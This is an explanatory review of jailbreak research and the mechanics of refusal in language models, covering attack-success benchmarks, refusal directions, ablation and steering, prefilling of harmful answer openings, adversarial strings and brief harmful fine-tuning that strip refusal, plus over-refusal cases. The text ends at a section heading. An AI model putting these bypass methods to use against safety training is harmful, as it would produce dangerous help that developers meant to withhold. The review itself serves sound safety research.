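# Does internal coherence between a model's representations and its outputs remove the gap that jailbreaks exploit?

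## What gap do jailbreaks exploit, and what would coherence mean?

A jailbreak changes a language model's input so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Companies train chatbots to refuse help with weapons of mass destruction or the exploitation of children, for example, and the chatbots usually do refuse when asked outright. Disguised requests succeed more often. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight models whose weights anyone can download, first plainly and then disguised by eleven known attacks. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones. The rise was about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models, while three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers to the disguised requests than to the plain ones.

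The most capable models have the same weakness. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, sets a deliberately low standard that several frontier models fail to meet. The standard requires reasonable safeguards against a fixed set of easily available jailbreaks related to weapons and cyberattacks.

A jailbreak that disguises a harmful request need not supply any of the harmful knowledge, because the model already has it. In some cases, the model's internal state even represents the disguised request as harmful while the model answers it. This suggests that making the internal state and the output agree might remove the gap that jailbreaks exploit. Whether it would depends on which internal states and which outputs have to agree.

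### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, developers adjust a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to gambling legislation and plant breeders' rights. Next-token prediction does not in itself favour declining a request over granting it.

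Safety fine-tuning comes after pretraining and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to predict those answers, using the same objective as in pretraining. When a request is harmful, the good answer is a refusal.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback works with comparisons instead. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

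$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. If a refusal scores 2 and a harmful answer scores 0, the formula predicts that people pick the refusal about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it was at the start of this stage.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found a way to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, takes pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ and minimises

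$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a frozen starting copy gives it, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting copy. Pairs the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight.

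These methods all score answers or their probabilities, and none of the objectives contains a term for what the model represents about the request. Two models that give the same probabilities to the same answers on the training prompts therefore get the same loss, even if one refuses because of an internal state that tracks harm and the other because of a feature that merely tends to accompany harm.

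Training can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. In Lambert's example from the early chat models, a user asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), and the model declines to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Such cases have become rarer, and Lambert attributes them more to the choice of training data and guidelines than to the training method itself. Over-refusal matters here because a model that refused everything would defeat every jailbreak. Maple and colleagues point out that a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". One explanation they consider for why some models did better under attack is that these models refused prompts that looked like jailbreaks, regardless of their content.

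### Counting jailbreaks

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that a judge, usually another language model, scores as obtaining a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on the judge. A simple method is to search for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count every response without one as a success. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used phrase matching to detect refusals but added a separate classifier for harmful content, because a response without an apology may still be incoherent or harmless.

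Refusals can fall sharply without a matching rise in successful jailbreaks. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) gave ten open models harmful requests in ordinary wording and in rewritten forms with the same meaning. Under one kind of rewriting, refusals fell from 93.2% to 25.4%, but only 5.0% of the responses to those rewritten requests were on topic, and 64.2% were about something else. Of all 12,000 responses in the study, 116 contained specific, usable harmful content. Bin Safi also cites earlier work in which changing only the permitted answer length shifted attack success rates by up to 30 points. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

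### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. In simplified form,

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention} + \text{MLP}$$

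where $x^{(l)}$ is the vector at the start of layer $l$, attention brings in information from this and earlier positions in the text, and the MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. Whatever one layer passes on to the next goes through these vectors, which makes them a good place to look for a concept like harmfulness.

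Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, with a vector lying further along a direction when the concept is more strongly present. To find such a direction, researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations (the vectors the model produces) for each set, and subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 prompts of each kind in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions at every layer and each token position just after the user's instruction, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on further prompts.

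As a simplified example, suppose the residual stream held only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), and two harmless prompts give (1, 3) and (3, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean, (2, 2), from the harmful mean, (5, 6), gives (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Dividing this vector by its length gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation's position along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second.

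| Prompt | Activation | Component along the direction | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 7) | 8.0 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Harmful B | (6, 5) | 7.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |
| Harmless A | (1, 3) | 3.0 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Harmless B | (3, 1) | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) |

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. In this example, it could classify a prompt as harmful if the prompt's component exceeds 5.3, the midpoint between the two groups. A new prompt at (5, 5) has a component of 7.0, so this probe would classify it as harmful.

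Steering and ablation change a model's activations to test the effect on its behaviour, whereas a probe leaves the model unchanged. Steering adds a multiple of the direction. Adding the full difference (3, 4) moves harmless prompt A from (1, 3) to (4, 7), the position of harmful prompt A. Ablation removes the component along the direction. For harmful prompt A, subtracting 8.0 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.8, 0.6). Ablation moves harmless prompt A to the same point, so the later layers of this tiny model could no longer distinguish the two prompts.

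Arditi and colleagues found that ablating their direction made real chat models answer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Unlike the example, a real residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so ablating one leaves every other difference between harmful and harmless prompts in place, perhaps including the ones that mark harm. Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a separate direction from each of several sets of prompts and tests these directions by steering and ablation, but does not claim that they cause refusal.

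A probe can find information in a model that never reaches its output. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on spotting hazards in clinical cases written by physicians. A probe on layer 23 separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen hazardous case scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one 98.2% of the time. The model's answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 53 percentage points, which is a little loose because AUROC measures ranking and the second figure measures detection. Still, the information was clearly there, and the answers failed to use it more than half the time.

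Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* treats the statement that a model "knew" about hazards it missed as shorthand for the narrower claim that someone can decode the information from its activations by a stated method. Likewise, saying that a model recognizes a harmful request means here that it has an internal state that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A probe can establish that this state exists, but testing whether it influences the answer requires an intervention such as steering or ablation.

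### Two gaps

The capability-behaviour gap is the difference between the harmful content a model can produce and what it normally produces when asked. For example, a model may have enough chemistry knowledge to explain how to make a nerve agent but refuse to do so. Its developers intend this gap. Much of the capability comes from pretraining. Lambert describes lighter forms of post-training as drawing out abilities the base model already has, but he doubts that this fits the newest models, whose developers spend far more computation on reinforcement learning.

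The recognition-refusal gap consists of the cases in which a model represents a request as harmful and answers it anyway. Suppose we describe each request with two numbers, the first for how strongly the model represents it as harmful and the second for how strongly the model tends to refuse it, and the model refuses whenever the second number exceeds 3. A plainly harmful request might be at (5, 5) and a harmless one at (1, 1). Over-refusal is at (1, 5), where the model refuses a request it doesn't represent as harmful. The recognition-refusal gap is at (5, 1), where the model strongly represents the request as harmful but complies.

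A model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it only if harmfulness and refusal vary separately inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that they do.

The capability-behaviour gap and the recognition-refusal gap can each exist without the other. The chemically knowledgeable model that refuses every request it marks as harmful has a wide capability-behaviour gap but no recognition-refusal gap. A weak model that marks a request as harmful, tries to help anyway, and produces nothing useful has a recognition-refusal gap but hardly any capability behind it. Every successful jailbreak exploits the capability-behaviour gap, since the attacker gets something that the model could produce but normally would not. Only some also exploit the recognition-refusal gap. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that others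 weaken the mark of harm itself while the model reads the prompt.

A version of the second problem is visible in a model's behaviour, without disguising the request or probing the model's representations. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) scored open models on whether they identified a harm and whether they gave guidance that would help cause it. It counts a case as "hypocrisy" when the model scores at least 4 out of 5 on identifying the harm and at least 3 out of 5 on harmful guidance. The rate was 4% for human trafficking, 39% for labour abuses and 79% for surveillance. In most of the surveillance cases, the model could explain why a system violated civil liberties but would also design it when the request was presented as an operational task.

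This is suggestive, but it does not establish a recognition-refusal gap as defined here, because a model that can identify a harm when asked one question may not recognize it while answering another. In Bin Safi's experiment, Qwen3-4B could pick out the meaning of a rewritten harmful request from four similar candidates in 78.5% of trials, yet it refused only 5% of those requests and mostly drifted off topic. Bin Safi concludes that the model can recover the meaning when the task calls for it but fails to do so in ordinary generation. To show a recognition-refusal gap, researchers need to find evidence that the model recognizes the harm in the same run that produces the harmful answer.

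### Three meanings of coherence

"Internal coherence" can mean at least three things in this setting, and they make different demands.

Recognition-refusal coherence means that a model refuses whatever it internally represents as harmful. In the picture with two numbers, no request would be at (5, 1), where the model recognizes harm but does not refuse. The property does not apply to requests that the model does not represent as harmful, so it neither rules out over-refusal nor protects against a disguise that moves a harmful request all the way to (1, 1). Chua and colleagues train models for something close to this property when they couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

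A model is consistent across prompts if it treats a plain request and a disguised version of it in the same way. Checking this means comparing two inputs, which doesn't require knowing what the model represents about either. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) defines consistency training as methods that train a model to behave similarly across related inputs. One method records the model's own response to the plain prompt and fine-tunes the model to give that response to the variants as well. Another instead pushes the residual-stream activations on the variants towards those on the plain prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tried both against jailbreaks. Both methods use the plain prompt as the standard, so a perfectly consistent model that answers a harmful request when asked plainly will also answer the disguised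 version.

Neither property implies the other. If a disguise hides the harm so well that a model doesn't internally mark the request as harmful, and the model refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one, it has recognition-refusal coherence but lacks consistency. A model that marks both versions as harmful and answers both is consistent, but it fails recognition-refusal coherence each time.

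The remaining meaning, full expression, is that the output includes everything the model knows that bears on the question. This is the most natural reading of "agreement between what a model knows and what it says". It seems right in the medical case, because a model that registers a hazard ought to mention it, but as a general rule it would rule out refusals whenever the model has relevant knowledge to withhold. If a user asks how to make a nerve agent and the model knows how, full expression requires it to give the instructions. The model could refuse only when it had nothing to withhold, and those refusals would protect nobody. Full expression would close the capability-behaviour gap by making the model agree to produce everything it can produce, so attackers would not need jailbreaks.

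A model could refuse by stating that it has the answer and will not give it. That refusal is honest, and it is reasonable to ask a model to be honest about what it withholds. But the instructions are still in the model's representations and missing from its output. If this refusal satisfies the rule, then the rule requires only that whatever the model does say be true, which allows it to stay silent on any number of subjects.

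Rafailov and colleagues describe this kind of training as a way to select what a model expresses from its much larger store of knowledge, and their examples don't involve danger. A programming assistant should understand common mistakes so that it can correct them, without making them in its own code. A model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, without asserting it in half of its answers. Refusal is an extreme instance of this selection. Oliver's Notes lists it among the ordinary reasons a model's output departs from its internal state, along with failures such as information that never gets routed to the output.

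A gap between what a model knows and what it says is therefore not in itself a defect. The coherence that might stop jailbreaks has to be either coherence between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, or consistency across prompts. Both allow the model to withhold what it knows.

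## How does safety fine-tuning make a model refuse?

Safety fine-tuning rewards refusals without specifying how a model should arrive at them, so researchers have had to work out what the training changed. Some compare the words a model produces before and after fine-tuning, and others compare its activations. Both approaches suggest that the change is small relative to its effect on behaviour.

### The 2023 account

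An influential early explanation of why safety training fails relied on outputs alone. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tried about 30 attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 and proposed two causes of failure, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can exploit these competing objectives by writing an input on which they conflict. If refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way, the rest of the training makes the model less likely to refuse. One attack of this type got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 25% of 32 harmful requests. A control version with the instructions reversed got none, so the conflict contributed to the result, not just the extra text.

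Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety fine-tuning does. A model may understand a request in an unusual format and know how to answer it, but never have learned to refuse requests in that format. More capable models can be more vulnerable to this. When Wei et al. tested one such format, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand the requests and gave harmful answers to only 3% of them, while GPT-4 could read the format and gave harmful answers to 34%.

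For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack worked on each model, even though the requests came from the developers' own safety testing. An answer counted as harmful if it was on topic, and nobody scored its accuracy. Training against particular attacks helped only with those attacks. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless control request in the same style, but other attacks still worked on it.

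Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would fix neither problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback penalises a model for drifting from its starting point, so the training objective trades safety off against behaviour learned in pretraining, whatever the model's size. A larger model can also interpret more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover them all. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement they called safety-capability parity.

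Later work has kept and refined the two categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) relates them to the domains of language that each stage of training covers, and notes that the specific reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model can resist individually. In 2026 tests by Maple and colleagues, the larger open models often resisted disguised requests better than the small ones. This shows that a bigger model isn't necessarily easier to jailbreak. It is consistent with the 2023 argument, which was about increasing scale without extending safety training to match.

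Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Open models allow a more direct comparison.

### A few tokens deep

Meta and Google have released both the base and the chat versions of some models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, used two such pairs, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, to find out where in an answer safety training makes a difference. At each position, they gave both versions the same request and the same beginning of an answer, then compared the probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

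$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability the chat model gives to token $v$ and $q(v)$ is the probability the base model gives it. The divergence is zero when the two models agree completely.

Suppose an answer can open with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant reply. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, while the chat model gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence is then 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.2) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.8), or about 1.54. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the choice may be between two ordinary words. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the chat model gives them 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is only about 0.002.

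Real models showed this pattern. The researchers paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model, then measured the divergence between the chat model and the base model along each answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and his co-authors call this shallow safety alignment.

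Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Starting an answer with a refusal phrase prevents most harmful answers, even in a model without safety training. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its answer with a refusal phrase, the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that help seldom follows "I cannot".

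The same tendency works against safety when an answer opens with compliance. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is a product,

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_1\mid x)\times P(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.0009 and the model looks safe. But if something forces the first token, only the 0.9 is left. In the experiments, fixing the first five tokens of a harmful answer led Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases, and fixing forty tokens led to 57.0%.

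Fine-tuning can also remove refusal quickly. After six training updates on harmful examples, the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%. The model's probabilities changed most for the first few tokens of its answers. Another experiment used a training objective that penalised changes to these probabilities, much more heavily for the first five tokens than for later ones. After longer fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this objective, compared with 88.9% with the ordinary one.

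### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training does little to teach the model anything deeper than an opening refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people write, and people don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on scores for its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the beginning of a harmful answer, so it is hardly ever penalised for what it would write next.

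*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why the start of a refusal gets a stronger training signal than the rest. If a model gives the correct token probability $p$, the training signal on that token's score has size $1-p$, so the model learns less from tokens it already predicts well. Before safety training, a base model might give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, which produces a signal of 0.95. A word in the middle of the refusal might already have a probability of 0.99, because the words before it make it predictable, so its signal is only 0.01. The paper proves that if the base model gives every late token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its late predictions at the start of training is at most proportional to $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The result covers both supervised fine-tuning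 and DPO.

The data only partly support the assumption. In the two Llama models measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, which weakens the signal without removing it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a different cause for the same concentration. It argues that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes mainly to its own term. Both mechanisms may operate, and both would make the shortcut a result of how language models learn from sequences, regardless of the training method.

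### Training a model to recover

If refusal is weak because the model was never trained to refuse after a harmful opening, training it to do so should help. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after $k$ tokens and a refusal follows. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to give the refusal, with $k$ set to zero half the time and drawn from 1 to 100 otherwise. They also included ordinary requests with the model's original answers to preserve its general behaviour.

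| Kind of attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining made the model slightly less helpful, as its win rate against an older model in a standard comparison fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The protection extended to attacks unlike the training examples, but was much less complete against optimised text. The retrained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

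Later work accepts this diagnosis but proposes different remedies. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, even after a long safe opening. Since a model trained to refuse more deeply at the start can still fail later, they propose training it to return to the refusal from any point in the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess a request before committing to a decision. The trained model's divergence from an untrained model then spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision, and fades as the answer continues. Overwriting the decision can make the reply either safer or less safe. The training therefore moves control of the reply away from the first tokens, but the reply still depends heavily on one decision.

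*ShallowDefend* describes current alignment as "known to be shallow", and *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same worry as a reason to start safety training during pretraining. But *ShallowDefend* cites the 2024 study for this claim, and that study measured models that are now old and small. It is harder to say how shallow safety training is in the newest commercial models, many of which reason at length before they answer.

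### The refusal direction

The divergence measurements locate refusal in the output. Arditi and colleagues looked for it in the residual stream and found a direction that affects whether a chat model refuses. When they ablated this direction at all layers and positions, the model answered harmful requests, which suggests that the direction is necessary for refusal. When they added it at a single layer, the model refused harmless requests, which suggests that the direction is enough to produce refusal.

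Ablating the direction changed little else. When the researchers built the ablation into the models' weights, Llama-3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on grade-school mathematics. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, where every model did worse and Llama-3 70B went from 61.8% to 59.5%. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

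Ablation requires access to the model's internals, but an input can have a similar effect. Arditi and his co-authors examined a string of text that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests. With the string present, the refusal direction was about as weak as for harmless prompts. The attention heads that normally write most strongly to this direction shifted their attention from the harmful request to the string. This was one string in one small model, so it doesn't establish how jailbreaks work in general.

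One result is harder to explain if refusal depends on a single direction. After that direction was removed from its weights, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests in a standard test when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), but to only 22.6% with Meta's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to more than 70% either way. Further tests suggested that the prompt's content was not the whole explanation, and Llama-2 may have had some other way of refusing.

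Arditi and his co-authors regarded their work as an existence proof and did not claim to know what the direction meant. It might stand for refusal, harm or danger, since harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in all of these. Later work, which *Minionese* (2026) reviews, has separated harmfulness from refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (November 2026) still used the basic method on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but it compared prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, which ties the direction more closely to the act of refusing.

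In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that fine-tuning changed the refusal direction more than it changed how the models represent truth. To find where a model stores a fact, they ran it on a true statement and a false one, such as two claims about which country a city is in. They then copied activations from the true run into the false run, one place at a time, to see where this moved the model's verdict towards "true". The resulting maps for Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning correlated above 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. A direction that separates true statements from false ones also changed little. By contrast, the fine-tuned model's refusal direction worked when transferred to the base model, but the base model's refusal direction had little effect on the fine-tuned model.

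However, base models already refused to a substantial degree in earlier work by Connor Kissane and colleagues. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* cites this result as a sign that fine-tuning amplifies mechanisms from pretraining. That interpretation fits the finding that base models completed a refusal once someone had begun it for them.

### More than one direction

Of the 2024 paper's claims, the one in its title, that a single direction mediates refusal, has held up least well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) started from a random vector instead of averaging activations. They adjusted it by gradient descent until ablating it removed refusals without changing answers to harmless requests, and adding it caused refusals. Compared with the earlier direction, theirs reduced the drop in TruthfulQA performance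 by 40% on average. Part of the side effect in the earlier experiments therefore came from the particular direction used, not from removing refusal itself.

They then searched for whole regions of such directions. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are two refusal directions at right angles, the combinations

$$\lambda_1 b_1+\lambda_2 b_2,\qquad \lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge 0$$

form a wedge between them, and the question is whether every direction inside the wedge also controls refusal. With more basis vectors the wedge becomes a cone. The researchers found working cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the dimension grew. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones.

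The directions in a cone could still all act on a single mechanism, even if they are at right angles, because the layers of a network mix directions together. In the experiments, ablating one direction in an early layer weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. The researchers therefore required that ablating either of two directions leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions nearly met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together produced more harmful answers, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the original direction. Ablating several average-based directions from different layers gave no such increase.

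This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, but it does not settle how many there are. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target answers, which they had generated using the original direction. They note that sharing targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The 2024 result still holds in a weaker form. A single direction is enough to switch refusal on or off in the models tested, but it is not the only direction that can do so.

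*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reaches a similar view by comparing different kinds of refusal. It derives eleven directions from different sets of prompts, including requests for help with crime, requests that lack necessary information, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In Gemma 2 9B, these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Ablating the safety direction removed most safety refusals but left refusal rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 on requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Ablating a direction averaged over all eleven sets had a much broader effect, reversing between 69.5% and 87.1% of refusals in three models, while most of the individual directions reversed fewer than a quarter.

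By contrast, adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The researchers used 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse, and selected them so that the unmodified model was right on exactly half of each group. Strong steering made the model refuse almost everything, and its accuracy stayed at around 50%. The choice of direction changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model raised a moral objection or mentioned being an AI. This steering makes a model more inclined to refuse but no better at telling which requests it should refuse.

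### Refusing because of harm and refusing because of ignorance

A model also declines when it doesn't know the answer. If that kind of refusal uses the same mechanism as safety refusal, part of what safety training strengthens is a general way of declining, with no special connection to harm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, a prompt might ask for the contact details of somebody who doesn't exist, and another for those of a real private individual. Each is paired with a similarly worded control that asks for something the model can properly provide. Subtracting the activations on each control from those on its counterpart gives one direction for ignorance and another for safety.

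Across six models, the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. The study also splits each direction into a common part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a remainder, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. The cosine determines both lengths, so they add no evidence. A unit vector at angle $\theta$ to another has a component of $\cos(\theta/2)$ along the line midway between them. Probes provide a better check. A probe for refusal in general scored about 0.45 higher in AUROC than a version trained on shuffled labels, while a probe for the type of refusal scored only 0.11 higher than its shuffled version.

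A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals from ignorance, but a probe trained on refusals from ignorance was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, not far above chance. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals rely more on a component the two share, while refusals from ignorance rely more on a separate one. The prompts may also contribute to this difference, since many of the unanswerable ones mention invented people or things, which a probe could learn to detect.

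The two types of refusal separate clearly only in the last layers. There, the component they share promotes words such as "sorry" and suppresses "yes" and "sure", while the difference between them separates words about availability from words about law and privacy. The researchers describe a process in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. Steering supported this account unevenly. Adding the direction for either type of refusal made the Llama model refuse many more harmless prompts but had a smaller effect on Gemma. The prompts are also more clear-cut than real ones, because the researchers kept only sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

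### A narrow gate

The output and activation measurements are consistent. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes how an answer opens. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction at the token positions just before that opening, and the shared component in the 2026 comparison raises the probability of words that begin a refusal. Refusal in these models acts as a check at the start of the answer. This check has more parts than the 2024 work suggested, and training can strengthen it or add others later in the answer, but it is narrow compared with everything the model can do once it starts to comply.

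This is why refusal is easy to bypass. Once a response opens with compliance, the model is past the point where safety training has the most effect, and suppressing a few directions in its activations stops the refusal from forming. Neither method gives the model new knowledge, and benchmark scores after ablation show that its general abilities remain almost intact. A jailbreak can therefore succeed by changing whether the model begins to refuse, without much changing what it knows or can do.

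## What happens to the harmful capability behind the refusal?

If safety fine-tuning mainly adds a check at the start of an answer, a model should keep most of the harmful capability it had before. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' weights before and after fine-tuning, and by trying to restore the old behaviour.

### Toxic language after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied toxic language in GPT-2 Medium, a small model that only continues text. They looked at its MLP layers, whose output is a sum over neurons,

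$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i g(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream, and each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. A neuron therefore adds a lot of its value vector to the residual stream when the stream lines up with its key, and hardly any otherwise. Some neurons' value vectors raised the probability of insults and obscenities.

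Lee and colleagues then used DPO to train the model on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the toxic value vectors had barely changed, and the parameters in every part of the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream so that it aligned less closely with the toxic keys.

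Suppose $x\cdot k$ for a toxic neuron fell from 2 to 0.2. The neuron still has the same value vector, and multiplying its key by ten brings the product back to 2. When Lee and colleagues enlarged the keys of seven toxic neurons in this way, the toxicity score returned to 0.458, with almost no change in how well the model predicted ordinary text.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) later corrected part of this explanation. They repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models, then gave the 256 most toxic neurons in each pre-DPO model their post-DPO activations. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the full drop in toxicity, with the highest figure in GPT-2 Medium. The rest came from small changes across all the MLP neurons. Roughly half of the neurons moved the model away from toxicity and half towards it, but the net effect was a reduction.

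Amplifying seven neurons was enough to bring toxicity back, but that didn't show that quietening them had removed it. The two studies agree on what survives. Yang and colleagues also found that the value vectors were nearly identical before and after training.

### Ten examples

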